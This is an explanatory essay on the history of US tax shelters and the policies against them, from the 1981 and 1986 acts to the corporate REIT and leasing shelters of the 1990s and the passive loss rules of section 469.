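One of those reasons was the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, which Congress passed partly to stimulate investment. It let owners depreciate most equipment over three, five or ten years and buildings over 15, much faster than the assets wore out. A $100,000 building produced $6,667 of depreciation a year on a 15-year schedule, compared with $5,556 on the 18-year schedule in Samwick's example. The period for buildings had risen to 19 years by 1986. The act also made the investment tax credit more generous.

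Under the act, the owner of an office building could take larger deductions in the early years, but the recapture rules then covered all of her depreciation when she sold. If she spread the deductions evenly instead, the whole gain qualified for the 20 percent rate. An investor who planned to sell within a few years could convert all of her depreciation into capital gain this way.

The same act contained the valuation penalty and new rules against straddles, so Congress increased the legal benefits of shelters while giving the IRS more tools against abusive ones. A private register of shelters recorded investments of $8 billion in 1981 and $9 billion in 1982, and forecast $11 billion for 1983.

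### Did investors move into real estate?

The at-risk rule exempted real estate, so one would expect investors to move there from films, farming and oil. Limited partnerships raised $87 million for real estate in 1975, the year before the rule, and $12.7 billion a decade later, according to figures from the investment firm Robert A. Stanger & Co. in the Los Angeles Times. Petska's *Further Examinations of Tax Shelters in the Post-Reform World* reports, from IRS data, that the annual losses of loss-making real estate partnerships grew from $15 billion in 1981 to $43 billion in 1985. The number of investors in these partnerships grew 13 percent a year, while the number in loss-making oil and gas partnerships fell 4 percent a year.

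These figures fit the idea that the exemption drew money into buildings, but two other changes could also explain them. The 1981 act made depreciation on buildings more valuable, and Petska attributes at least some of the decline in oil and gas partnerships to market conditions. The IRS data cover the years after 1981, so they can't show what happened when the at-risk rule was new, and they don't track individual investors from one kind of shelter to another.

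In census data from before the 1981 act, corporations owned 29 percent of rental properties with 50 or more apartments in the 1971 survey and 12 percent a decade later (Gravelle 1987, *Tax Policy and Rental Housing*). By then partnerships owned 56 percent. This could mean that partnerships had grown because of their tax advantages, but Gravelle warns that the mix of buildings also changed and that it is very difficult to say what caused the decline in corporate ownership.

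She also questions whether real estate was popular because the law favoured it. She argues that equipment had more generous tax breaks and that investors would have bought more of it if Congress had not restricted leasing. From 1971, for example, individuals who leased out equipment made by others could claim the investment credit only on short leases with substantial running costs. If she is right, restrictions on one kind of asset can push investors towards another, although historically the most popular shelter was oil and gas, which the at-risk rule also covered.

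The evidence on straddles is more direct. The 1981 rules exempted short-term stock options, and the Joint Committee on Taxation reported two years later that taxpayers were widely using straddles in those options.

### Losses and unresolved cases

The net losses of limited partnerships rose from $18.7 billion in 1983 to $35.5 billion in 1986. General partnerships, which include many ordinary professional firms, made profits over the same years, so partnerships of both kinds together lost only $2.6 billion in 1983 and $17.4 billion in 1986. Real estate accounted for $26.7 billion of the limited partnerships' losses in 1986, according to Nelson and Petska's *Partnerships Passive Losses and Tax Reform*. The number of partners in loss-making limited partnerships rose from 2.9 million to 5.1 million from 1983 to 1986.

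Some of these losses were real, because partnerships owned buildings without tenants or oil wells that were no longer profitable. By late 1989 some analysts thought that at least 70 percent of real estate partnerships would lose money if they sold everything. In 1986, partnership losses offset 9 percent of the income of all taxpayers who had more than $250,000 before losses. Among those in the group who paid less than 5 percent of their income in tax, the share was nearly 48 percent, up from 36 percent in 1983.

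In testimony cited by the Senate Finance Committee (1983), the Commissioner of Internal Revenue estimated that abusive shelters alone cost $3 billion or more a year. The IRS was examining 284,828 returns with shelter issues in September 1982, up from about 400 a decade earlier. It closed 71,793 during 1982, and at that pace clearing the backlog would have taken about four years even with no new cases. By 1983 the number under examination had grown to about 325,000.

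The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, was falling behind too. It had 10,522 shelter cases at the start of 1982 and 15,693 at the end. Over ten months of that year it received 6,780 new shelter cases and disposed of 2,362. In 1983 the total passed 18,000, a third of all the cases before the court. By then some promoters were selling shelters that could succeed only if the IRS never examined the buyer's return.

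Enforcement was difficult partly because the IRS had to pursue each partner separately, even when hundreds had claimed shares of the same loss. In 1982 Congress let the IRS settle the tax treatment of a partnership in a single proceeding that bound all the partners. The change applied only to tax years beginning after 1982, so it did not help with returns already under examination.

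## The case for closing schemes one at a time

By the late 1990s, the tax shelters that most worried American officials were those used by large corporations. Congress, the Treasury Department and the IRS had closed several one by one. In February 1999 the Clinton administration instead proposed a general rule that would have let the Treasury Secretary disallow a tax benefit from any transaction whose expected profit before tax was insignificant compared with the tax it saved. Lawyers, accountants and corporate tax managers objected, and the Treasury Department replied that July in its study of corporate shelters, often called the white paper.

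Few of these critics argued outright for closing schemes one at a time. The Tax Executives Institute (1999), which represents corporate tax managers, agreed that a problem existed but wanted a measured response. The New York State Bar Association did not yet support the general rule, though it thought the country might eventually need one. Still, most of their objections to a general rule are also reasons to prefer narrow rules.

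### Objections to a general rule

A company can usually tell whether a narrow rule covers a planned deal. The administration's definition of avoidance gave less guidance. Some investments that Congress wanted to encourage, such as low-income housing, also earn little before tax, so the administration exempted any benefit that Congress had "clearly contemplated". Critics answered that it is often hard to know what Congress contemplated. Treasury officials admitted they could not tell how their definition would apply to *Cottage Savings*, a well-known case in which a savings association arranged a transaction to deduct losses it had already suffered but not yet claimed. Tax experts disagreed about whether the transaction was abusive.

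According to the Association of Corporate Treasurers (1999), a common complaint was that the proposals would affect too many ordinary business transactions. If a company abandons a profitable lease because its lawyers cannot rule out a penalty, the company loses the profit and the government gains nothing. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants would accept the proposed 40 percent penalty only with a definition narrow enough to stop the IRS from using the penalty to harass honest companies. The Tax Executives Institute set up a task force to look for alternatives that would not endanger lawful tax planning.

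Critics also disliked letting officials decide what counted as a shelter. They feared that an IRS examiner would threaten to call a deal a shelter to win concessions on something else. When Congress bans a particular transaction, elected legislators decide, and companies can know in advance what is forbidden. The Treasury Department partly accepted this point and revised the proposal so that the rule would apply without a decision by the Secretary. It also suggested sending every shelter dispute to the IRS's national office. But not all narrow rules came from Congress, since the Treasury closed some shelters by regulation.

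### Three corporate shelters

Most corporate shelters of the 1990s reduced taxable income without reducing the profit that companies reported to shareholders. In the Treasury Department's example, a company earns $1,000 and pays tax at 35 percent. If a shelter removes $200 from its taxable income, its tax falls from $350 to $280, or 28 percent of its reported profit. Some companies had begun to treat their tax departments as profit centres and to compare this percentage with their competitors'.

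Accounting firms and investment banks sold the same designs to many clients. One large accounting firm reportedly kept databases of about 1,000 tax-saving ideas. Many designs needed a partner that owed no American tax to take income that would otherwise be taxable. The partner might be a foreign bank, a pension fund or a city, and it received a fee or an unusually high return.

The liquidating REIT (real estate investment trust) needed no such partner. A REIT is a company that holds property or mortgages and can deduct the dividends it pays, so normally only its shareholders pay tax on its profit. The dates below come from the Treasury's example, and the amounts are invented.

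1. At the start of 1995 a bank moves $1 billion of mortgages, which earn 7 percent a year, into a new REIT. The bank keeps all the common shares. Because a REIT needs at least 100 shareholders, it issues a few preferred shares to 99 friendly people, usually the bank's employees.
2. On 31 December 1995 the REIT adopts a plan to liquidate within two years. It pays the bank the $70 million of interest it has earned that year and calls this a liquidating payment.
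3. It pays over the interest for 1996 and 1997 in the same way, making the last payment on 30 December 1997.
4. The REIT deducts all three payments, because one section of the tax code counted liquidating payments as dividends.
5. The bank reports no income, because another section let a parent company receive the assets of a liquidating subsidiary tax-free.

Nobody pays tax on $210 million of interest, which saves the bank $73.5 million at a 35 percent rate. The mortgages held by REITs with few real owners grew from $9 billion in 1995 to $111 billion in 1997. In 1998 Congress required the parent to report a liquidating payment as a dividend whenever the REIT had deducted it. The law covered payments made after 21 May 1998, so it also applied to REITs already partway through a liquidation. The Treasury Department estimated that the law would save about $34 billion over ten years.

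Fast-pay stock also used a REIT. Suppose a company and a foreign bank each put $1,000 into a REIT, which lends the $2,000 at 7 percent for ten years. The bank holds special shares that pay 14 percent, so it receives all $140 of interest each year. Part of each payment returns the bank's own money, but tax law treated the whole payment as income, and the bank owed no American tax on it. After ten years the dividend drops to 1 percent and the REIT buys back the special shares for $100. The company liquidates the REIT and takes the remaining $1,900, a gain of $900 on which it expects to pay no tax.

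One investment bank reportedly arranged nearly $8 billion of these deals in a few months. The Treasury Department learned of them early in 1997 and announced on 27 February that it would write regulations against them. The proposed regulations appeared almost two years later. They covered tax years ending after 26 February 1997, so investors gained little by hurrying into new deals in the meantime.

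Life insurance took longer to deal with. Companies bought policies with a savings element on the lives of their employees and borrowed the money for the premiums. They deducted the interest every year but paid no tax as the policies grew in value. Kenneth Kies, then chief of staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, described a corporation that wired out $1 billion of premiums in the morning and borrowed it back in the afternoon. Each year of the arrangement added another $35 million of permanent tax savings.

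In 1986 Congress had stopped companies from deducting interest on more than $50,000 of such borrowing per insured person. Companies responded by buying smaller policies on many more people, sometimes on their whole workforce. A company with 20,000 employees could still deduct the interest on $1 billion. In 1996 Congress ended the deduction for interest on any loan that could be traced to the policies, except on up to $50,000 of borrowing for each of up to 20 policies. The same company could then deduct the interest on at most $1 million.

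A year later officials learned that some businesses planned to insure their customers and pay the premiums out of general borrowing, which nobody could trace to the policies. Congress blocked this in 1997, but only for policies on people who were not employees. Banks and other companies with large debts kept insuring their employees with general borrowing, and sales of bank-owned life insurance rose sharply. The administration asked Congress to close this gap in 1998 and again in 1999.

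The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the 1996 and 1997 laws would raise over $18 billion in ten years. The REIT law brings the total to $52 billion from three narrow provisions. *Forbes* magazine and others guessed at the time that all corporate shelters cost the government about $10 billion a year. If both figures are roughly right, the three provisions dealt with about half the revenue lost to corporate shelters. But the $34 billion for REITs is the amount the Treasury expected to lose if the shelter continued, and some of the banks that could no longer use it may have found other ways to avoid the tax.

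### The Treasury's objections to narrow rules

Treasury officials thought they could not keep up with new schemes, despite nearly 30 narrow provisions in the previous few years. They could act only against schemes they knew about, and audits were finding fewer of them. The IRS audited 77 percent of companies with more than $100 million of assets in 1980 but only 35 percent in 1997, although growth and inflation had also pushed more companies over that threshold.

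They also argued that every added rule made the tax code more complicated and gave planners more provisions to exploit. The liquidating REIT, for example, came from two provisions that each made sense alone. In 1986, Congress enacted complex limits on credits for foreign taxes, and some later shelters were designed to get around them.

New rules usually applied only to future deals, which encouraged promoters to sell as many as possible before a rule took effect. Officials also worried that a specific ban would weaken the general doctrines that courts use against artificial transactions, because it might suggest that the transaction had been legal until then.

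Some of these problems can be remedied while keeping the rules narrow. The Treasury Department said it would go on closing individual shelters and proposed to assign more staff to finding them. It also considered retroactive regulations, which Congress had restricted in 1996 but still allowed to prevent abuse. The department had not yet used that power. A milder option was to let existing deals keep only the benefits they had earned before the new rule. However, companies value narrow rules partly because they can rely on the law as it stands, and retroactive rules would take away some of that certainty.

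Faster action would still not help much if clients could switch to a similar scheme at little cost, as many did with life insurance. Leasing deals from the same period are an even clearer example.

### From lease-in, lease-out to sale-in, lease-out

A lease-in, lease-out deal, or LILO, gave a company large deductions in its early years and taxable income much later. An IRS ruling on these deals, *Rev. Rul. 99-14* (1999), gives the example of a foreign city that owns property worth $100 million with 50 years of useful life left. An American company leases the property from the city and immediately leases it back, so the city never stops using it.

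The company borrows money and pays much of its rent in advance. The city puts most of the payment into deposit accounts at an affiliate of the company's lender. These accounts cover the city's rent under the second lease and the price of ending the arrangement. The city keeps the rest as its fee. Because the deposits guarantee almost everything the company is due to receive, the company takes hardly any risk and earns hardly any profit before tax. But the tax rules for prepaid rent let it deduct its own rent well before it reported the matching income. In some deals the claimed return after tax was above 18 percent.

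According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Another SILO Pulled Down*, the IRS moved to deny these benefits as early as 1996, but two large banks, KeyCorp and PNC, took part in LILOs until 1999. In March of that year the IRS ruled that the deals lacked economic substance and produced no tax benefits, even for companies that had already signed them. The Treasury also changed the treatment of prepaid rent for leases signed after 18 May 1999.

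In a sale-in, lease-out deal, or SILO, the investor claimed to have bought the property before leasing it back. It could then claim an owner's deductions, chiefly depreciation, and no longer needed the old rule on prepaid rent. The rest of the deal could stay much the same. *Restating earnings from lease deals?* (Gillispie, 2005) describes a typical LILO or SILO, in which a European government agency passes its railway cars or electricity network to an American investor and leases them back. Investors also made such deals with tax-exempt bodies in the United States.

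SILOs remained available for almost five years after the LILO regulations. In October 2004, President Bush signed the American Jobs Creation Act, which ended the tax benefits for deals made after 12 March of that year. The leasing provisions were major sources of revenue in the bills that led to the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Implications of SILOs, QTEs, and Other Leasing Transactions with Tax-Exempt Entities*.

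At least some investors used both kinds of deal. KeyCorp and PNC had taken part in LILOs until 1999, and in 2008 a federal court in Ohio upheld the IRS's refusal to let them claim deductions from a SILO. Two banks are too few to show how much of the LILO business moved to SILOs.

The 2004 act was harder to escape than the 1999 regulations. *SILOs and LILOs Demystified* (Tax Notes, 2010) explains that the act generally prevents an investor who leases property to a tax-exempt body from deducting losses greater than the income from that property. An investor with $5 million of rent from a city's trams and $12 million of deductions can use only $5 million of them that year. The limit applies whether the deductions come from rent or depreciation. The law firm Wood LLP later wrote of such leasing deals that "no one would try one today".

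Many investors also had to give up benefits from older SILOs, so switching to these deals to get round the 1999 regulations often only delayed the tax. In February 2005 the government designated the deals abusive and warned that the IRS would challenge them (Treasury Department, *Treasury Press Release on Abusive "SILO" Arrangements*). More than two-thirds of the participants in LILOs and SILOs accepted a settlement the IRS offered in 2008, and nearly all of those who went to court lost.

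### When a narrow rule is enough

The REIT law worked well because it ended the mismatch the shelter depended on, in which the REIT deducted a payment that the bank did not report as income. After 1998, the REIT's deduction made the payment taxable to the bank, and using different mortgages or shareholders would not have changed that. The Treasury Department described no successor to the shelter in July 1999, although a year is a short time in which to judge the law.

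The fast-pay regulations also targeted an essential feature. They treated the special shares as if the company had issued them itself, so putting a REIT in the middle no longer changed the tax. The Treasury could write this narrow rule only because Congress had given it a broad power in 1993 to disregard intermediaries in financing deals.

The insurance and LILO rules targeted features that planners could easily replace, such as the size of a policy, the source of a loan or the investor's status as a tenant. After 1997, however, the substitutes for the insurance shelter suited fewer companies, mainly banks and others that already had large debts, so the government probably recovered some revenue even though the avoidance continued.

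The close substitute for LILOs was already visible in 1999, without the benefit of hindsight. Investors had long bought equipment with borrowed money, leased it out and claimed the depreciation, an arrangement called a leveraged lease. In the white paper, the Treasury Department named the deductions from standard leveraged leases as a benefit that its general rule would leave alone. The general rule might therefore not have stopped SILOs quickly either, because investors could have argued that their SILOs were standard leveraged leases.

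## The case for closing a whole category: the passive loss rules of 1986

Congress had been attacking partnership shelters with narrower rules since 1976 when it took a broader approach in the Tax Reform Act of 1986. The act added Section 469 to the tax code, which generally stops investors from using losses from any kind of business they do not help run to offset their salaries, dividends and interest.

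### How the rule works

Section 469 sorts income into three groups. Active income is income from work, including wages and the profits of a business in which the taxpayer takes a substantial part. Portfolio income is mostly interest, dividends, royalties and gains on the investments that produce them. Passive income comes from other businesses the taxpayer owns a share of, and from most rental property. Passive losses can reduce only passive income.

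Suppose a surgeon earns a salary of $200,000 and has a $50,000 loss from a limited partnership that she joined after the act. Under the old law she would have reported income of $150,000, and at a tax rate of 50 percent the loss would have saved her $25,000. Under section 469 she pays tax on the full $200,000. If she also has a $20,000 profit from another partnership, she can set $20,000 of the loss against it and carry the other $30,000 forward to a later year.

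An investor can carry unused losses from a passive activity forward indefinitely. When she sells her whole interest in the activity to an unrelated buyer, she can deduct all of them, first from her gain on the sale, then from other passive income, and finally from income of any kind.

*Tax Sheltering of Income* (Crimm and Brenneman, 1987) reports Congress's reasoning that an investor's true gain or loss can finally be measured when she sells. Suppose the surgeon's $50,000 loss was all depreciation on a building that kept its value. The depreciation lowered her basis, so when she sells for what she paid, she has a taxable gain of $50,000, and the stored loss cancels it. If the building really lost $50,000 in value, she has no gain on the sale and can deduct the stored loss from her salary.

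Congress phased the rule in for people who already owned shelters. They could still deduct 65 percent of their passive losses from other income in 1987, but the share fell each year and reached zero in 1991. The rule also covers some companies with few owners, so that an investor cannot avoid it by putting a shelter into her own company. It does not cover widely held corporations, so it did not restrict the corporate shelters of the 1990s.

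### Who counts as active

A taxpayer materially participates in a business if her involvement is regular, continuous and substantial. In a report for the Congressional Research Service, Mayer (1991) lists seven tests from the Treasury's regulations, any one of which is enough. The simplest requires more than 500 hours of work in the year, or about ten hours a week. Someone who works more than 100 hours also qualifies if nobody else works longer, and so does someone who does substantially all the work. Other tests are based on total hours across several businesses or on participation in earlier years, and the last depends on all the circumstances.

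The law presumes that limited partners are passive, but the regulations make an exception for a limited partner who works more than 500 hours. The exception mainly protects the government, because without it the manager of a profitable business could hold his share as a limited partner, call the profit passive, and offset it with losses from old shelters.

The rules treat rental property as passive even if the owner works on it full time, unless an exception applies. Congress believed that rentals needed little management relative to the money invested.

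### Why a new scheme does not help

Under the at-risk rule, an investor who could not deduct a film partnership's losses could buy into an office building instead, or sign a personal note that nobody would collect. Neither helps under section 469, which treats a surgeon's $50,000 loss as passive whether it comes from a film, a building or a herd of cattle, and regardless of who lent the money. To use the loss before she sells her stake, she must work enough hours in the business herself or own something that produces passive income.

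Johnson (1996) points out in *Inefficiency Does Not Drive Out Inequity* that lawyers and accountants can create some tax advantages just by drafting documents. A limit on how investors use losses also applies to these new schemes. Johnson compares section 469 to older rules that make taxpayers hold certain losses until they have income to match.

The rule can also stop people from making bad investments for the sake of a deduction. In one of Mayer's examples, an investor puts $25,000 into a business that loses $2,500 in a year but produces $10,000 of artificial deductions. If he can deduct all $12,500 from other income at a 31 percent tax rate, he saves $3,875 in tax and comes out $1,375 ahead. If he has no passive income, section 469 makes him wait for the deduction, and he is $2,500 poorer that year.

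A rule that covers a whole category may make some older, narrower rules unnecessary. In *Tax Rules That Can Be Repealed or Modified*, Nellen (2025) credits section 469 with curtailing the shelter industry and argues that Congress can now repeal the at-risk rule and a separate limit on deductions for renting out a home.

### Finding passive income

Investors with losses they could not deduct soon looked for passive income that the losses could offset. Brokers called the losses PALs, for passive activity losses, and sold "passive income generators", or PIGs. A typical PIG was a partnership that bought a fully let building with little or no borrowing, so that the rent exceeded the deductions.

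This took a lot of money. In the Los Angeles Times' *Many who claimed shelters out in cold*, an executive at a firm that packaged real estate partnerships estimated in 1987 that an investor might need to invest $1 million to absorb $100,000 of losses. On that estimate, the surgeon would have to invest $500,000 to use her $50,000 loss and save $14,000 of tax at a 28 percent rate. A rich investor could move money out of bonds to do this, but a dentist who had bought shelters out of his salary probably could not.

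Putting the bonds into a partnership would not work, because interest stays portfolio income even when a passive business earns it. But some kinds of rent closely resemble interest. Goldberg's *The Passive Activity Loss Rules* describes an investor who buys a building without a loan and leases it back to the seller, collecting predictable payments much like a bond's. The Treasury could not easily classify such leases. If it called them portfolio investments, investors who bought the same buildings with borrowed money could escape the passive loss limit. If it called them passive, everyone with unused passive losses would have a safe source of income to absorb them.

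Congress's negotiators had suggested treating the profits as portfolio income and the losses as passive. Goldberg thought a court might reject such a regulation as contrary to the statute. By 1991, according to Mayer, temporary regulations had reclassified several kinds of passive income to stop investors from using it this way.

Master limited partnerships, whose shares trade on stock exchanges, posed a larger threat because they could turn the profits of whole businesses into passive income. Late in 1987 Congress stopped investors from using other shelter losses against that income. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Strict Rules Govern Those That Have Survived*, private partnerships remained available, and promoters restructured some that had been producing losses to pay out income. Congress and the Treasury were again writing narrow rules, but these protected the boundary of a category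 and did not have to address each shelter separately.

### Becoming active, and the exceptions

Other taxpayers tried to show that their losses were active. Goldberg considered a landlord who offered tenants secretaries, copying and a library, and claimed to be selling services instead of renting out offices. He doubted that this would work with long leases. A law firm had a better chance if it bought the floor it occupied and deducted the depreciation from its fees. If it bought four more floors and let them to others, the losses on those floors would be passive.

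The presumption that limited partners are passive weakened as businesses adopted a newer form, the limited liability company, whose owners can manage it without becoming liable for its debts. Several courts refused to presume that all such owners were passive, so the owners could use the ordinary participation tests. This helps an owner with losses, but one who wants passive income may participate too much for his income to count as passive.

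Congress also wrote exceptions into the law.

- **Small landlords** can deduct up to $25,000 a year of rental losses from other income if they own at least 10 percent of the property and help make decisions such as approving tenants. The allowance shrinks by $1 for every $2 of income above $100,000, so someone with $120,000 can deduct $15,000 and the surgeon can deduct nothing. PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §469*, a copy of the current statute, still has the same $25,000 and $100,000 figures, so inflation has made the exception much less generous.
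- **Owners of working interests in oil and gas wells** can deduct losses without doing any work, provided that their form of ownership does not limit their liability. Oil prices had collapsed, and Congress wanted to attract outside money. Goldberg calls the exception a political compromise.
- **Real estate professionals** have had an exception since 1993. Work as an employee does not count towards it unless the employee is also a part-owner of the employer, with a stake of about 5 percent or more.

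Some real estate professionals claimed that the 1993 exception made all their rental losses deductible. According to Justia's summary of one such case, *Gragg v. United States* (2016), the court held that the exception only removes the presumption that rentals are passive. Taxpayers must still show that they materially participated in the rental itself.

Owners of short-term lets can get round the rules without a career in real estate. Under the regulations, a property does not count as a rental if customers stay for seven days or less on average. This exception suits hotels, but it also covers a house let by the weekend. If the surgeon spends 110 hours a year on bookings and repairs at such a house, and nobody else spends more, she could treat a $50,000 loss as active. A colleague with the same salary who lets an identical house by the year generally could not.

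Two other rules limit this. A separate cap on deductions applies if the surgeon's family uses the house for more than 14 days or a tenth of the days she lets it at a fair rent, whichever is longer. In 2017 Congress enacted section 461(l), a limit on "excess business losses" that can apply even to an active owner.

### What happened to the losses

Individuals' claimed partnership losses fell from $61.2 billion in 1986 to $38.4 billion in 1989, according to IRS figures in Petska's *Partnerships, Partners, and Tax Shelters after Tax Reform, 1987-1989*. They fell by $17 billion in 1987 alone. The Treasury estimated that the new rules disallowed about $10 billion of partnership losses that year, so claims would have fallen by about $7 billion without them.

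The partnerships' own losses changed less. Partnerships in real estate and in oil and gas lost $57.9 billion in 1986 and $56.8 billion in 1989. Corporate partners could still use such losses, and individuals trying to sell their shares found few buyers in a weak property market. Even so, real estate losses, which had been growing quickly before 1986, levelled off afterwards.

Some investors seem to have moved towards passive income. The number of partners in profitable limited partnerships rose from 4.7 million in 1986 to 7.7 million in 1989, while the number in loss-making ones rose only from 5.1 million to 5.6 million. The partnership income individuals reported grew by $13 billion in 1987, the largest increase of the decade to that point. Petska suggests that investors may have been rearranging their investments to absorb losses, but a stronger economy could have had the same effect.

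Partnership figures show no sign that investors rushed into the oil and gas exception. The number of loss-making partnerships in that industry fell by 17 percent a year from 1987 to 1989, and their losses fell too. Rising oil prices explain part of this. The figures also leave out investors who owned wells directly, and unlimited liability may have deterred others.

### Real losses and untouched tax breaks

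Section 469 delays deductions for real losses as well as artificial ones. Suppose the surgeon is a limited partner in a restaurant and her share of its cash losses is $50,000. At a 28 percent tax rate, deducting the loss now saves her $14,000. If she cannot deduct it until she sells in ten years, the same saving is worth about $5,400 today at an interest rate of 10 percent. The restaurant's manager can deduct the same loss at once. Goldberg sees no justification for this, and Mayer warns that it may discourage investments that make sense without any tax benefit.

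In 1973 the Treasury proposed a more selective rule, a "limitation on artificial losses", which would have delayed only the part of a loss that came from accelerated deductions. It would not have affected the restaurant's losses. But officials would have had to identify the accelerated deductions and keep separate accounts for each activity, and Congress rejected the plan in 1976.

The rule also does not affect some artificial deductions. *Tax Policy and the Passive Loss Rules* (Hymel 1998) uses an example from *When Good Preferences Go Bad* (Zelenak 1989). A $100 building earns $10 of rent and loses $2 of its value in a year, but the law allows $5 of depreciation. An investor who pays cash reports $5 of income but has really made $8. If she borrows the $100 at 8 percent, she makes nothing and reports a loss of $3. Both versions contain the same $3 artificial deduction, but section 469 affects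 only the second. Hymel argues that Congress should repeal the rule and, if necessary, restrict the tax breaks themselves. She thinks Congress was trying to avoid that political fight.

Theodore Sims wanted Congress to target loans from sellers and then repeal section 469. He expected competition to remove the remaining advantage of shelters. If ordinary interest is 10 percent and the top tax rate is 40 percent, a top-rate investor keeps 6 percent after tax. Such investors would bid up the price of a tax-free investment until it also paid 6 percent, so they would earn no more from it than from ordinary interest.

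Johnson, who debated Sims in 1996, replied that this had never happened, even in the large and efficient market for tax-exempt municipal bonds. There are too many tax-favoured investments for top-rate investors to buy them all, so sellers must offer terms that also attract people with lower rates. If municipal bonds pay 8.5 percent, for example, they match the after-tax return on a 10 percent taxable deposit for someone with a 15 percent tax rate, while a top-rate investor earns 2.5 points more from the bonds than from the deposit after tax.

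He argued that shelters would be wasteful even if Sims were right about prices. Suppose a top-rate taxpayer puts off $400,000 of tax for a year by borrowing $1 million at 10 percent to plant herbs, which return 6 percent. The delay costs her $24,000 after tax. The government must borrow the missing $400,000 at 10 percent, which costs it $36,000 after the tax it collects from its lenders.

Yet Johnson conceded that the lines section 469 draws are hard to defend in theory. Passive investors can have real losses, and people who work in a business are usually just as willing to claim artificial ones. He still supported the rule because he thought shelters did enough harm to justify a rough remedy.

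In 1997 a committee of the American Bar Association discussed whether Congress could repeal the passive loss rules (section 469). According to Hymel, its members agreed that the old shelter industry was dead and that the rules had little theoretical justification, but did not agree on how much the rules had contributed to the industry's collapse. The 1986 act had also cut tax rates, slowed depreciation on buildings and ended the exclusion for capital gains. Samwick later tried to estimate how much the passive loss rules had mattered compared with these changes.

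## The case for lowering the payoff: rate cuts and lost preferences in 1986

Even if no rule forbids a shelter, it can fail when the tax it saves no longer covers its costs. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top tax rate on individuals from 50 percent to 28 percent and ended or reduced several tax breaks that shelters relied on. Samwick argues that these changes did more than the passive loss rules to end ordinary partnership shelters.

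### The bargain

*The Economic Effects of the Tax Reform Act of 1986* (Auerbach and Slemrod 1997) calls the act the most sweeping change to the federal income tax since World War II. Congress meant the act to leave total revenue unchanged, so the revenue lost to lower rates had to come from other taxpayers or other income. The House version of the bill would have cut the top rates to 38 percent for individuals and 36 percent for companies. The Joint Committee on Taxation (1986) estimated that the cuts would cost $222 billion over five years and that ending the investment tax credit would offset more than half of that.

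The final act went further, cutting the top rates to 28 percent for individuals and 34 percent for companies. The new rates took full effect in 1988, after a year of blended rates, according to the Bureau of National Affairs' *Comparison of Current Law and Tax Reform Act of 1986* (1986).

*The Effects of Tax Reform on Tax Expenditures* (Richardson, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, projected how much revenue each tax break would cost the government in 1991.

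| Tax break | What Congress did | Cost under old law | Cost under new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of 60% of long-term capital gains | Ended it | $56.1 billion | $0 |
| Investment tax credit | Ended it | $38.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Fast depreciation of equipment | Changed it | $23.9 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Fast depreciation of commercial buildings | Slowed it | $12.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
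| Tax-free interest on general state and local bonds | Left it alone | $17.4 billion | $10.9 billion |

The remaining $1.6 billion for the investment credit came from unused credits that taxpayers had carried forward. Congress did not change the bond exemption, but its cost fell because an exemption is worth less when tax rates are lower. A top-rate investor with $1,000 of tax-free interest avoided $500 of tax under the old law and $280 under the new one.

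### What a tax loss was worth

Suppose a top-rate investor deducts $1,000 of depreciation on a building that keeps its value, then sells it five years later. Under the old law, the deduction saved her $500 right away but lowered her basis, which added $200 to her tax on the sale. At an interest rate of 10 percent, $200 due in five years is worth $124 today, so she was $376 ahead. Under the new law, she saves $280 now and pays $280 on the sale, which is worth $174 today. She is $106 ahead, all of it from deferral, because the gain is no longer taxed at a lower rate than ordinary income.

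The investor also had fewer deductions after 1986. A $100,000 commercial building had produced $5,556 of depreciation a year on an 18-year schedule, but produced only $3,175 on the new 31.5-year schedule. Investors in equipment kept a fast schedule but lost the investment credit, which had been worth the same at any tax rate.

The changes also ended a practice called churning, in which investors sold a building so that the buyer could depreciate it all over again. The economist Roger Gordon, in a comment printed with Samwick's paper, gives the combined tax saving of buyer and seller as approximately

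(t × Z − g) × (P − B)

where t is the tax rate on ordinary income, Z the present value of $1 of future depreciation, g the tax rate on capital gains, P the price, and B the seller's remaining basis.

Suppose the price is $50,000 more than the basis. With 18-year depreciation and 10 percent interest, Z is about 0.46, so the buyer's extra deductions were worth about $11,400 at the old 50 percent rate. The seller owed $10,000. Together they gained $1,400, and the building could be resold the same way a few years later. Under the new law, t and g are both 28 percent and Z is always less than 1, so the sale always costs the pair more tax than it saves. In this example, the buyer's deductions are worth about $4,200 and the seller owes $14,000.

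Some shelters only moved income from one year to the next. An investor in a cattle-feeding partnership could buy a steer in the autumn, deduct $252 for feed and care, and report $277 of income when the partnership sold the animal in the spring, for a real profit of $25. The delay helped people whose income was about to fall, since they deducted the costs at a high rate and paid tax on the proceeds at a lower one. In one of Samwick's examples, a couple earns $180,000 one year and $60,000 the next. Moving $60,000 into the second year saved them $3,531 under the 1986 rates but would have cost them $943 under the 1988 rates, because a surcharge raised the marginal rate to 33 percent on a band of fairly high incomes.

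### Samwick's calculations

In Samwick's example, the $100,000 building returned 21.88 percent a year under the old law. The new tax rates, slower depreciation and full taxation of capital gains reduced the return to 14.17 percent. Adding the passive loss rules reduced it only to 13.15 percent, since the investor could still deduct her stored losses when she sold the building.

His equipment investor puts in $10,000, collects $1,020 a year after fees, depreciates the equipment fully over five years and then sells it for $9,000. Without any borrowing, she earned 8.22 percent under the old law. Ending the investment credit alone would have cut her return to 5.64 percent, and the passive loss rules alone would have cut it to 6.58 percent. Lowering the tax rate after ending the credit would have brought the return back up to 7.24 percent, because she would have paid less tax on the sale.

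| Annual return after tax | Old law | Old law plus passive loss rules | New law without passive loss rules | New law in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, three-quarters borrowed | 21.88% | about 18% | 14.17% | 13.15% |
| Equipment, no loan | 8.22% | 6.58% | 7.24% | 6.78% |
| Equipment, half borrowed | 14.38% | 7.47% | 7.28% | 5.81% |
| Equipment, with a sham $30,000 note | 43.08% | 10.76% | 12.06% | 6.78% |

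Samwick's argument depends partly on adding the passive loss rules last, when the other changes had already removed most of the tax advantage. Applied to the old law, the rules would have cut the return on equipment bought half with borrowed money by almost seven points, nearly as much as ending the credit. For the building, his cash flows imply a fall of three to four points, assuming that the investor could deduct her stored losses at the 50 percent rate when she sold. The rules could therefore have removed much of the tax advantage on their own. But Samwick was asking whether Congress needed them in addition to its other 1986 changes, and adding them last is the right way to answer that question.

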